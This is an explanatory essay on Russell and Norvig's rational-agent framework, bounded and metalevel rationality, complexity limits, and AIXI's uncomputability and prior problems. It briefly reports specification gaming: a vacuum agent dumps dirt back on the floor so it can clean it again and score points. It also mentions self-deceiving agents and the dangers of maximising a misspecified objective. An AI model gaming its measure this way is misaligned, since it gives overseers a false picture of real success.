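# Perfect and bounded rationality in Russell and Norvig's account of AI agents, and the limits of utility maximisation in open environments

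## The rational agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is a university textbook by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, who headed a computing division at NASA and later directed research at Google. The first edition came out in 1995, followed by others in 2003, 2009 and 2020. By 2023 the book's website listed more than 1,500 schools that had adopted it, and many people in the field treat it as the standard introduction.

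The book covers search, logic, probability, learning, language and robotics, all connected by the idea of a rational agent. A rational agent is a system that chooses the action with the best expected result, given what it has perceived and what it knows. On this view, artificial intelligence (AI) is the design of such systems. Russell and Norvig concede that no machine can fully meet this ideal in a complicated environment. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether this shortfall calls for a small fix or a different ideal.

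### Agents, functions and programs

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that one can regard as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They intend the definition as a tool for analysis, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Even a clock counts as a degenerate agent, because moving its hands is the right action even though it perceives nothing.

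A percept is what an agent perceives at one instant, and a percept sequence is the complete history of its percepts. An agent can respond only to what it has perceived so far, so specifying its action for every possible percept sequence describes its behaviour completely. This description is the agent function. The university course slides *Artificial Intelligence* write it as f : P∗ → A, where P∗ is the set of all percept histories and A is the set of actions.

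The third edition of the textbook has a toy world for trying out these terms, in a chapter again called *Intelligent Agents*. A vacuum cleaner lives in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. Its table begins like this:

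| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| A clean | Right |
| A dirty | Suck |
| B clean | Left |
| B dirty | Suck |
| A clean, then A clean | Right |
| A clean, then A dirty | Suck |

The last two rows describe histories that this vacuum cleaner will never have, because it moves to B after finding A clean, but the function still covers them. With four possible percepts at each step, a complete table for a lifetime of 1,000 steps would need about 10^602 rows.

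Nobody builds an agent by writing out such a table. The agent program is the code that produces the actions on a given machine, and for the vacuum cleaner it takes a line or two. The program receives one percept at a time and must store whatever history it needs. Russell and Norvig illustrate the difference with the square-root key on a calculator. A table of the right answers would be enormous, but a few lines of code using Newton's method can compute them all. For chess, they estimate that the table would have about 35^100 entries. The designer would need a very long time to fill it in, and an agent that relied on it could not adapt if the environment changed unexpectedly. Yet they insist that the table would produce exactly the behaviour wanted. The agent function does not specify how long a program takes to choose an action, so two programs can share the same function even if one answers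 in a second and the other in a century.

### Judging the agent from outside

Comparing different ways of filling in the table requires a performance measure, an external standard for judging the agent's success. Russell and Norvig reject asking the agent how well it thinks it has done, because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted something they failed to get. The third edition explicitly ties the measure to the states of the environment, because an agent scored by its own opinion could achieve perfection by deceiving itself.

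Choosing the performance measure is harder than it looks. Suppose the designer rewards the vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift. In a 1995 footnote, Russell and Norvig imagine a clever agent that brings in a load of dirt every morning, cleans it up quickly and scores well, and they warn that "you often get what you ask for". By the third edition the warning is in the main text, and the agent now dumps its dirt back on the floor and cleans it up again. They recommend rewarding what one actually wants, a clean floor, with one point for each clean square at each time step. A machine that does a mediocre job all day can still reach the same average as one that cleans furiously between long breaks, and Russell and Norvig leave open which is preferable.

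### What rationality depends on

In the 1995 edition, what is rational at a given moment depends on four things:

- the performance measure;
- everything the agent has perceived so far;
- what the agent knows about the environment;
- the actions it can perform.

An ideal rational agent responds to every percept sequence with the action that has the highest expected score on the performance measure, given the evidence of its percepts and any knowledge its designer built in.

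Whether an agent is rational depends on the performance measure and on the agent's knowledge, sensors and environment. *Intelligent Agents* claims that the simple vacuum cleaner is rational if the measure awards one point per clean square per step over 1,000 steps, the agent knows the layout but not where the dirt lies, its sensors are accurate, and clean squares stay clean. The same agent can be irrational if the measure also deducts a point for each move. Suppose both squares start dirty, the agent starts on A, and clean squares are counted after each action. The agent cleans A at step 1, moves at step 2, cleans B at step 3, and spends the remaining 997 steps moving between two clean squares. It scores 1,998 under the original measure, but only 1,000 once its 998 moves are deducted. An agent that stopped after cleaning B would score 1,997 with the deduction.

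Relying on built-in knowledge also carries a risk, which Russell and Norvig illustrate with the dung beetle. The beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the ball would still be there. Russell and Norvig call an agent autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They say a truly autonomous agent should be able to succeed in a wide variety of environments, given time to adapt.

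### Maximum expected utility

A performance measure scores the agent from an outside observer's point of view. An agent that has to weigh outcomes for itself can use a utility function, which assigns a real number to each state of the world, or to each sequence of states, with higher numbers for those it prefers. A goal only divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Russell and Norvig describe two situations in which this division is too crude. In the first, goals conflict, as speed and safety do. In the second, the agent has several goals but can reach none of them with certainty, so it must weigh each goal's likelihood of success against its importance.

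The rule for choosing is to maximise expected utility. Write e for the agent's evidence (its percepts and its knowledge), a for an action, s for a possible outcome and U(s) for the utility of that outcome. Then

EU(a | e) = Σₛ P(s | a, e) × U(s)

and the rational choice is an action a for which EU(a | e) is highest. In words, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability if the agent takes the action, adds up the products and picks the action with the largest total.

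An automated taxi, one of the textbook's running examples, can illustrate how a rational agent chooses between two routes (the numbers here are invented). The motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes, because of a jam, with probability 0.2. The side streets always take 35 minutes. If every minute subtracts one point and nothing else matters, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28, against −35 for the side streets, so the taxi should take the motorway. If the passenger also has a train to catch in 40 minutes, and catching it is worth 100 points, the motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × (100 − 20) + 0.2 × (−60) = 52, against 100 − 35 = 65 for the side streets. The taxi should then take the side streets, even though the travel times and probabilities are the same.

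The same arithmetic gives the value of information. If the taxi could learn beforehand whether there was a jam, it would take the motorway on clear days and the side streets otherwise, for an expected 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 65 = 77 points. A reliable traffic report is therefore worth up to 12 points to it. Under Russell and Norvig's definition, an agent can also be irrational because it failed to gather information. A pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking has no evidence of the approaching lorry, but they say the crossing is still not rational, because crossing blind is too risky and looking first was an available action with a better expected result.

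### The man and the aircraft door

In Russell and Norvig's best-known example, a man walking along the Champs-Élysées sees an old friend across the street. He looks and sees no traffic nearby, and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross. Before he reaches the other side, a cargo door falls off an airliner passing at 33,000 feet and crushes him. Russell and Norvig argue that crossing was still rational, because he acted well on what he could perceive and know. Radar to detect falling doors, or a steel cage to repel them, would have made him more successful but no more rational.

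In the third edition, Russell and Norvig write, "Rationality maximizes expected performance, while perfection maximizes actual performance." An engineer would have to know the future to build an agent that always takes the action that turns out best, so perfection would be useless as a specification.

The falling aircraft door is less fanciful than it sounds, since Russell and Norvig cite a 1989 *Washington Post* report on new door latches for Boeing 747s. A pedestrian who had read the report could have included the door in his calculation with a minute probability, without changing which action came out best. The example is convenient for the theory because what he should do is the same whether or not he thought of the door. That will not be true of every possibility that an agent fails to consider.

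### Why they preferred this definition

Researchers have defined AI in other ways. The fourth edition's opening section, *What Is AI?*, sorts the definitions by whether they locate intelligence in thought or in behaviour, and whether they measure it against human performance or an abstract ideal. Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's, sets human behaviour as the standard. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used human thought as the standard, and compared the reasoning steps of their General Problem Solver program with those of people working on the same problems. The logical tradition that began with Aristotle aims at correct inference.

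Russell and Norvig use aeronautics to argue against making imitation of humans the goal of AI. Engineers got aircraft to fly once they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics, and no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as building a machine that could pass for a pigeon. Russell and Norvig also object to making correct inference the goal. Conventional logic needs certain knowledge, which agents seldom have. Probability theory fills that gap, but even perfect reasoning does not by itself produce action, and some good actions involve no reasoning. For example, pulling a hand back from a hot stove by reflex usually works better than deliberating first.

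The rational-agent approach has two advantages. It is more general than the logical approach, because inference is only one of several ways to arrive at a good action. Its standard is also "mathematically well defined and completely general", so a designer can often derive from it an agent that provably meets it, which is largely impossible when the aim is to copy people. This second advantage is a little weaker than the wording suggests, because the mathematics is exact only once somebody has supplied the performance measure, the actions, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A designer can list these in a paragraph for the two-square vacuum world, but nobody has a complete list for a taxi, which Russell and Norvig chose partly because there is no limit to the novel circumstances it can meet.

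### From the first edition to the fourth

The core of the definition has stayed the same through every revision. The second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2003) calls a system rational if it does the "right thing", given what it knows. That edition also credits control theory, game theory and economics with contributing to the idea, and adds a section on the ethics of AI. The third edition (2009) puts more weight on environments that an agent can observe only in part, and adds probability models for cases where it is uncertain which objects exist. The vocabulary also changed after the first edition of 1995. The "mapping" from percepts to actions became the agent function. The first edition had summed up an agent's job as percepts, actions, goals and environment, which gave way to a task environment made up of performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors.

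In the fourth edition's *What Is AI?*, a rational agent still aims at the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. The deeper change is that Russell and Norvig now call the whole approach the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine optimises it. They find the same pattern in control theory, where a controller minimises a cost, in statistics, where a decision rule minimises a loss, and in economics, where a decision maker maximises utility. They then qualify the standard model in two ways.

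Russell and Norvig qualify the rational agent model in two ways. First, they write that perfect rationality "is not feasible in complex environments", because the computational demands are too high. They keep it as a good starting point for theory, and use the term limited rationality for acting appropriately when there is no time for all the computation one might like. The second qualification goes further. They write that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run", because it "assumes that we will supply a fully specified objective to the machine". Unlike chess, driving a car does not come with a built-in objective.

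The publisher's list of changes for Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) accordingly includes a more general definition of AI systems, under which an agent may be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it works for. Russell has since said the omission was his own. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian science site ERR Novaator, he said that the first edition's agent framework had been very useful in organising the field's work, but that he had failed to notice the standard model inside it. A single performance measure cannot include everything that matters in the real world. He added that the first edition already contained examples of the problem, such as the robot vacuum cleaner.

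No fifth edition appears to have come out by October 2026. In that interview, Russell said only that he and Norvig might write one, and the later of two catalogue entries from the publisher, for Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is for the fourth edition.

### What the formula takes for granted

Both qualifications correspond to parts of the expected-utility formula. One concerns the sum, which the agent has to work out for each action before it is too late to act. In traffic, the world changes while the agent is still calculating. If it cannot finish, we need another account of what it should do. It might think only for as long as more thinking is worth the delay, run the best program its hardware allows, or, as Simon proposed, stop at an option that is good enough. The other qualification, about the objective, concerns U. An agent that maximises the wrong U may do more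 damage the better it maximises, which raises the question of how a machine should act when it does not know exactly what people want.

The sum runs over outcomes s, so the notation also assumes that someone has listed the outcomes, and the actions too, before the agent chooses. The table of contents for the Global version of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, fourth edition, has a section on "Unknown Preferences" and, three chapters later, one on "Open-Universe Probability Models", so the book includes tools for uncertainty about what people want and about which things exist. Critics doubt that any such tool covers a possibility nobody has conceived of.

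Finally, U gives every outcome one real number, which puts them all on a single scale. In 1995 Russell and Norvig promised to show that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function". The proof depends on axioms about rational preferences, and not everyone accepts that a rational agent must obey them.

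## Perfect and calculative rationality, and why no machine achieves the first

An agent needs time to calculate expected utilities, and its surroundings keep changing in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore distinguish two standards of rationality. An agent is perfectly rational if at every instant it takes the action with the highest expected utility, given the information it has gathered. It is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began to deliberate.

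Suppose the automated taxi is ten seconds from a junction where it should turn left, but its route program needs forty seconds to work this out (the numbers are again invented). A perfectly rational taxi would turn left at the junction, while a calculatively rational one would find the right answer half a minute after driving past.

Some real programs meet the calculative standard. Russell and Subramanian mention certain planners based on logic, as well as evaluators for influence diagrams, which are graphs showing a decision, its uncertain factors and its payoffs. They also describe a chess program that always chooses the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. If the clock allows three minutes, the program could need more than 10^44 years.

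Calculatively rational programs came out of a deliberate research strategy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted researchers to achieve capability in principle before worrying about capability in practice, and Russell and Subramanian thought he was probably right for the field's early years. Researchers designed these programs first, then sped them up with shortcuts and approximations, hoping to get close to perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such designs were a poor place to start, but admitted they had no proof.

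### Feasible and computable functions

The textbook's agent function leaves out how long the program takes. Russell and Subramanian's version accounts for this by specifying what the agent does at every time step, with doing nothing counted as an action. A program that is still calculating at step 12 therefore produces a different function from one that has already answered, even if both reach the same answer.

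If the agent may find itself in any of several environments E, with probabilities p(E), the value of an agent function f is

V(f) = Σ_E p(E) × U(the history of states that f brings about in E)

and a perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = argmax_f V(f)

which means whichever f makes V(f) largest. The search for the largest value covers every agent function, including those that no machine could produce.

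The machine enters the definitions separately. An architecture M takes in a percept, runs its program for one time step and puts out an action, which may be no action if the program has not finished. Each program l that M can run thus produces an agent function, written Agent(l, M), with all its delays included. Collecting these functions gives

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M}

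M can be perfectly rational only if f_opt belongs to Feasible(M). f_opt was defined without reference to M, so it may not belong to this set. Russell and Subramanian argue that f_opt is infeasible for M in all but trivial environments, because the next percept usually arrives before a program can finish computing the best action.

A function is computable if some program eventually outputs its values, but feasible only if the output comes at the right moment. The taxi's left turn is computable but not feasible on the taxi's present hardware. A computer five times faster would produce the answer after eight seconds, which would make the turn feasible.

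Russell and Subramanian apply the distinction to a personal computer playing grandmasters under tournament rules. A program could search every line of play to the end and pick the best move against perfect defence. Because chess is finite, the search would eventually end, but the program would lose on time first. A perfectly rational player treats the clock as another percept and moves before time runs out. Russell and Subramanian claim, without a formal proof, that no possible program can play this way.

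Perfect and calculative rationality coincide in a simple enough environment. For example, any computer can run the two-square vacuum cleaner's program before the next percept arrives. Russell and Subramanian note that Levesque and Brachman proposed in 1987 to keep environments simple for this reason, and that Doyle and Patil argued strongly against the idea in 1991. To follow the proposal, a taxi's designer would have to keep the taxi off ordinary roads, which are too complex.

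### How quickly the possibilities multiply

For chess, computing every answer in advance and storing it in a lookup table would avoid the delay, but the table would be too large to build. By the textbook's estimate, it would need 35^100 entries, or about 2.6 × 10^154, while the observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms. Russell and Norvig add that an agent could not learn the table instead, because learning the right entries would take forever.

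A much smaller problem has the same kind of growth. Suppose an agent has two actions, receives one of two observations after each action, and acts T times. A deterministic plan specifies the first action, then the second action for each of the two observations, then the third for each of the four pairs of observations, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 decisions with two options each, so there are 2^(2^T − 1) plans.

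| Steps (T) | Decisions in one plan | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions is not necessarily hard. A thousand names have more than 10^2,500 possible orders, yet a computer can alphabetise them in a moment. Similarly, the agent here doesn't have to compare whole plans. It can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for each history of actions and observations. For T = 10 there are only 4^10 complete histories, about a million. For T = 50 there are about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a computer some 40 trillion years at a billion a second. A proof that perfect rationality is out of reach in general must also rule out cleverer methods.

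### What the complexity results prove

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

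The agent must compute the probabilities P(s | a, e) in the expected-utility formula before it can compare actions. AI programs often store probabilities in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Inference means computing the probabilities of some variables after observing others. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard, essentially because a network can encode any logical formula. Each true-or-false variable in the formula becomes a fair coin flip, and further variables evaluate the formula step by step. The probability that the formula comes out true is then the fraction of possible coin results that satisfy it. A program that could compute this number could also determine whether the formula can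 be true at all, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

Dagum and Luby extended the result in 1993 to two kinds of approximation. An absolute approximation lies within ε of the true probability, and a relative one is within a factor of 1 + ε. If the true probability is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, an absolute approximation may lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and a relative one between about 0.27 and 0.33. Huggins reports that finding either kind deterministically is NP-hard. A randomised algorithm cannot reliably do it in polynomial time either, unless NP problems are much easier than theorists expect.

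Choosing actions is a further difficulty, even when the probabilities are known. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state of the world, and the chances of each next state depend only on that state and the chosen action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy for such a process is P-complete. This means a computer can do it in polynomial time, but dividing the work among many processors probably wouldn't speed it up much. The time is polynomial in the number of states, however, and a world described by only thirty on-off features has over a billion states.

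If the agent receives only clues about the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. It is then among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a polynomial-time algorithm is even less likely than for NP-complete problems. The theorem covers a finite number of steps and allows policies of any size. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the task of finding the best small policy in a lower class, though one still at least as hard as NP. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected value is PSPACE-complete even if the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state.

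Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm, however long it runs, can determine for every probabilistic planning problem whether some plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold. Similar questions about total reward are undecidable even when later rewards are discounted, meaning that they count for less. With discounting, however, Leike and Hutter show that an agent that knows its environment can compute a policy whose value is within any chosen distance of the optimum, because rewards far enough in the future barely affect the total.

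These theorems apply to families of problems that grow without limit. Chess on an ordinary board has a fixed size, so the theorems do not rule out a perfectly rational chess computer. Russell and Subramanian's claim about chess depends on the size of the game and the speed of real computers. Given the theorems, however, a designer should not expect to find one fast method for every uncertain environment.

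### AIXI, the ideal without limits

In all these problems, someone has described the environment to the agent. AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has neither that help nor any limit on computation. In each cycle it acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts by giving some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more for those that have shorter programs. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Writing w_ν for the weight of environment ν, AIXI predicts its next percepts with the mixture

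ξ = Σ_ν w_ν × ν

and takes the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ, with later rewards discounted. As percepts arrive, environments that predicted them well gain weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states exactly what is optimal about this. Other agents may earn more in a particular environment, but none earns more on average over all of them, weighted by the same prior. Shane Legg and Hutter used this average as a numerical measure of intelligence, on which AIXI gets the top score by definition.

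AIXI is uncomputable because of the halting problem: no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish or produce more output. Computing ξ requires determining which of infinitely many programs will eventually generate the history AIXI has seen. A computer could run more and more of these programs and add up the weights of those that do, but there would be no way to tell how much weight was still missing.

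Leike and Hutter also ask whether a computer could converge on AIXI's choices. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even though nobody can tell when that has happened. The original AIXI is not limit computable. One reason is that detecting when two actions have exactly equal value may take infinitely long, even though either action would do. Another is that the original formula for value conditions on the agent surviving forever. Leike and Hutter obtain a limit computable version by changing the formula and accepting any action whose value is close enough to the best. A user could stop this version at any time and get a provisional answer, but would not know how good it was.

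Even with unlimited computation, a designer would still have to choose a prior. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they define an environment that matches ξ while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" puts nearly all its weight on that environment.

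An agent with this prior never finds out that the prior is wrong, because the punishing environment and ξ predict the same percepts for as long as it follows the policy. If it starts out 99 per cent sure that deviating will be punished, it stays 99 per cent sure, and it will stick to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn an average reward above about 0.01. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns one point for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy is right about only one bit in three, AIXI will still follow it and do worse than random guessing. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and this one never departs from the policy, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed.

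The same construction undermines the intelligence measure. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary prior, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the measure's prior is chosen to suit it. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones.

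A defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation from some standard machine leaves open which machine is standard, and it would not always exclude the dogmatic prior. For example, with a threshold of 0.01, the standard machine can run on the dogmatic one after a prefix of at most seven bits.

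Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter discuss a different exploring agent that does approach the best possible average performance whatever the prior, but to do so it must sometimes take actions that it has good reason to think extremely damaging or dangerous.

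### Whether approximation is enough

Nobody plans to build AIXI itself, and an engineer may reply that a machine only has to come close to the ideal. Chess programs show that a machine can play excellently even when a problem is hard in the worst case. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without searching the game to its end, and modern programs are far stronger. But human players fall short of perfect rationality too, so beating them doesn't measure how far a program is from f_opt.

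Replacing exact answers with approximate ones does not always make a problem easier either, as Dagum and Luby's 1993 theorem shows for Bayesian networks. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij made the same point in 2011. If an exact calculation is intractable, approximating it may be intractable too, so anyone who claims that an agent does this still has to explain how.

Restricting the problem can make inference tractable. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some classes of network allow exact inference in less than exponential time. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, showed that approximation is efficient when a network contains no extreme probabilities. For each value of each variable, they divide the highest conditional probability by the lowest. If an alarm sounds with probability 0.9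 during a burglary and 0.001 otherwise, the ratio is 900. Their randomised algorithm runs in polynomial time as long as no such ratio grows faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. The coin-and-formula network breaks this condition, because a variable that evaluates part of a formula has probabilities of 0 and 1. Huggins concludes that nearly deterministic variables cause the difficulty. Real environments contain many of these (a car with an empty tank does not start), so an engineer has to check whether the restriction holds.

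Approximations to AIXI raise a similar problem. Leike and Hutter prove that some computable policy scores as close to AIXI as one likes. The policy is a lookup table of AIXI's own actions for the first k steps, with k large enough that discounting makes the rest negligible. But AIXI's actions are uncomputable, so the proof doesn't provide a way to fill in the table. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that limiting computation does not fix a bad prior either. For AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded time and program length, there is a prior that stops it from acting at all. *From AGI to ASI* is more hopeful. It describes the existing approximation algorithms as impractical, but takes them as a sign that scores on the intelligence measure can rise gradually with more computation and data, given the right algorithms.

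The case for approximation is strongest when the error is bounded for a restricted class of problems, or when the approximation has a record of good results on the task. In either case, f_opt may still serve as a target, but it does not help the designer decide how long the agent should think or which program would do best on the available hardware.

### Doing without logical omniscience

A perfectly rational agent has to know everything that follows from the facts it has observed, including every mathematical truth that bears on its choice. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience.

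*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a bet to illustrate the obstacle to perfect rationality. One option pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Standard Bayesian decision theory recommends calculating the digit and choosing the first option if it is 1, but the calculation is probably far beyond any real computer. If the agent can only guess the digit, it seems rational to value the first option at 0.5, like a coin toss, and take the 0.6. A theory that assumes omniscience cannot represent this uncertainty about arithmetic.

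Omniscience can also lead to contradiction. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses A in this problem and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows everything knows which option it will take. If it will take A, then B is worth 1 and is the better choice. If it will take B, then B is worth 0 and A is better, so no such agent can choose optimally. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this case for its simplicity, but similar circular problems arise whenever agents reason about one another's choices.

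Their alternative concerns an agent that faces a long series of decisions and learns from them. At each step it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get and then receives the reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
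- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a remote digit of π and a sure payment x, which varies from step to step. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises x. This promise is always kept, so after some point the agent's estimate may not fall below x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis yield about 0.5 on average, more than promised, so the agent's estimate must eventually reach at least 0.49. The same holds for every promise below 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate either, its average reward has to match the larger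 of x and 0.5 at each step. This requires almost always taking the payment when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below. In the problem where the omniscient agent failed, a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.5 is always right, and the agent learns to take A.

A computer can run such an agent. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one by holding an auction among hypotheses at every step. The highest bidder determines the agent's action, pays the reward it promised and receives the reward the agent obtains. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small regular allowance lets each of them bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount would not be enough.

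The theory does not tell an agent how to make a single difficult decision. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could explain how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent also aims only for the reward from the present decision, regardless of its effect on later ones. Both conditions concern the long run, so an agent could choose badly a billion times in a row and still satisfy them.

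## Metalevel rationality: deciding how long to think

An agent that cannot finish its calculations in time has to decide when to stop. The statistician I. J. Good considered this problem for chess programs in 1968. Three years later he distinguished perfect rationality, which he called "type I", from "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition of type II as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". AI researchers also call it metalevel rationality, because the agent decides on two levels. At the object level it chooses an action in the world, and at the metalevel it chooses which computations to run before acting.

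Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's definition as a comparison between pairs, each consisting of a series of computations and the resulting action. A metalevel-rational agent carries out the best pair. With three minutes for a chess move, it runs whichever search finds the best move in that time. A perfectly rational player might well make the same move, but Russell and Subramanian call such agreement "accidental", because the metalevel-rational agent might have chosen a different move if it had searched for longer.

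### What a computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed Good's idea into a method in the late 1980s and set it out in a 1991 book, *Do the right thing*. According to Furcy's summary of the book (1999), they treat a computation as an action whose utility depends on the time it uses and on how it may change what the agent does next.

Write U(a) for the agent's present estimate of the value of action a, and U_c(a) for its estimate after computation c. The value of the computation is then

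V(c) = E[max_a U_c(a)] − max_a U(a) − cost(c)

or the expected value of the best choice after computing, minus the value of the present best choice, minus the cost of the time.

Suppose a game program estimates that move A is worth 0.50 and move B is worth 0.45. It can run a computation that will show B is really worth either 0.65 or 0.25, with equal probability. The program will switch to B if the answer is 0.65 and stay with A if it is 0.25, so computing raises the expected value of its choice from 0.50 to 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.575. The computation is worth running only if the time it takes reduces the expected value by less than this gain of 0.075.

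If the computation could only move B's estimate to 0.49 or 0.41, it would be worthless, because the program would play A either way. Computing more about A, the current favourite, can also help. If a computation would move A's estimate to 0.60 or 0.40, the program would switch to B after the lower result, and its average gain over both results would be 0.025.

The calculation resembles the one for the taxi's traffic report, except that a computation only works out what the agent's information already implies. A logically omniscient agent would therefore never need a computation.

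A computation's value also depends on the other actions available. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which one action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. If those are the only two actions, learning the first one's value has an expected gain of 0.25, while learning the second one's has none, since the agent would choose the second action anyway. If a third action with a known value of 1 is added, the expected gain from learning the first action's value stays at 0.25, but the gain from learning the second's rises to 0.375. The agent should now investigate the second action first, although neither uncertain action has changed.

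Russell and Wefald's ideal procedure is to keep running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then take the action that looks best. To make this manageable, they assume that the utility lost by delaying action depends only on how long the computation takes, according to Liu's summary of their chapter *Rational Metareasoning* (1999). That assumption can fail for the automated taxi. If it is ten seconds from a junction, a longer delay rules out turning left but not driving straight on, so the utility lost depends on which action turns out to be best.

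### Algorithms that can stop at any time

An agent has little choice about how long to think if its program produces nothing until it finishes. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988 for a program that improves its answer as it runs and has one ready whenever the agent interrupts it. Chess programs do this by iterative deepening. They search every line one move deep, then two moves deep, and so on, and keep the best move from the last completed search.

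If the agent knows how quickly its answers tend to improve, it can work out when to stop thinking. Suppose the taxi plans its route at the kerb while the passenger waits (the figures are invented).

| Planning time (seconds) | Expected journey (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 1,405 |
| 10 | 1,380 | 1,390 |
| 15 | 1,376 | 1,391 |

The taxi should set off after ten seconds, because another five seconds of planning would save only four on the road. This stopping rule works if each extra step of planning saves less time than the one before. If the planner would find a much better route after 20 seconds, a taxi that considered only the next five seconds of planning would leave too early.

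### The trouble with looking one step ahead

Russell and Wefald's game program used a similar shortcut, valuing each computation as if it were the last one before acting (*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, 1989). *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the full value, which also counts the benefits and drawbacks of continuing optimally afterwards. Calculating this requires looking ahead through all the sequences of computations that might follow. Russell and Wefald used the one-step version because it was practical, though they showed that the assumption behind it was "untenable in general".

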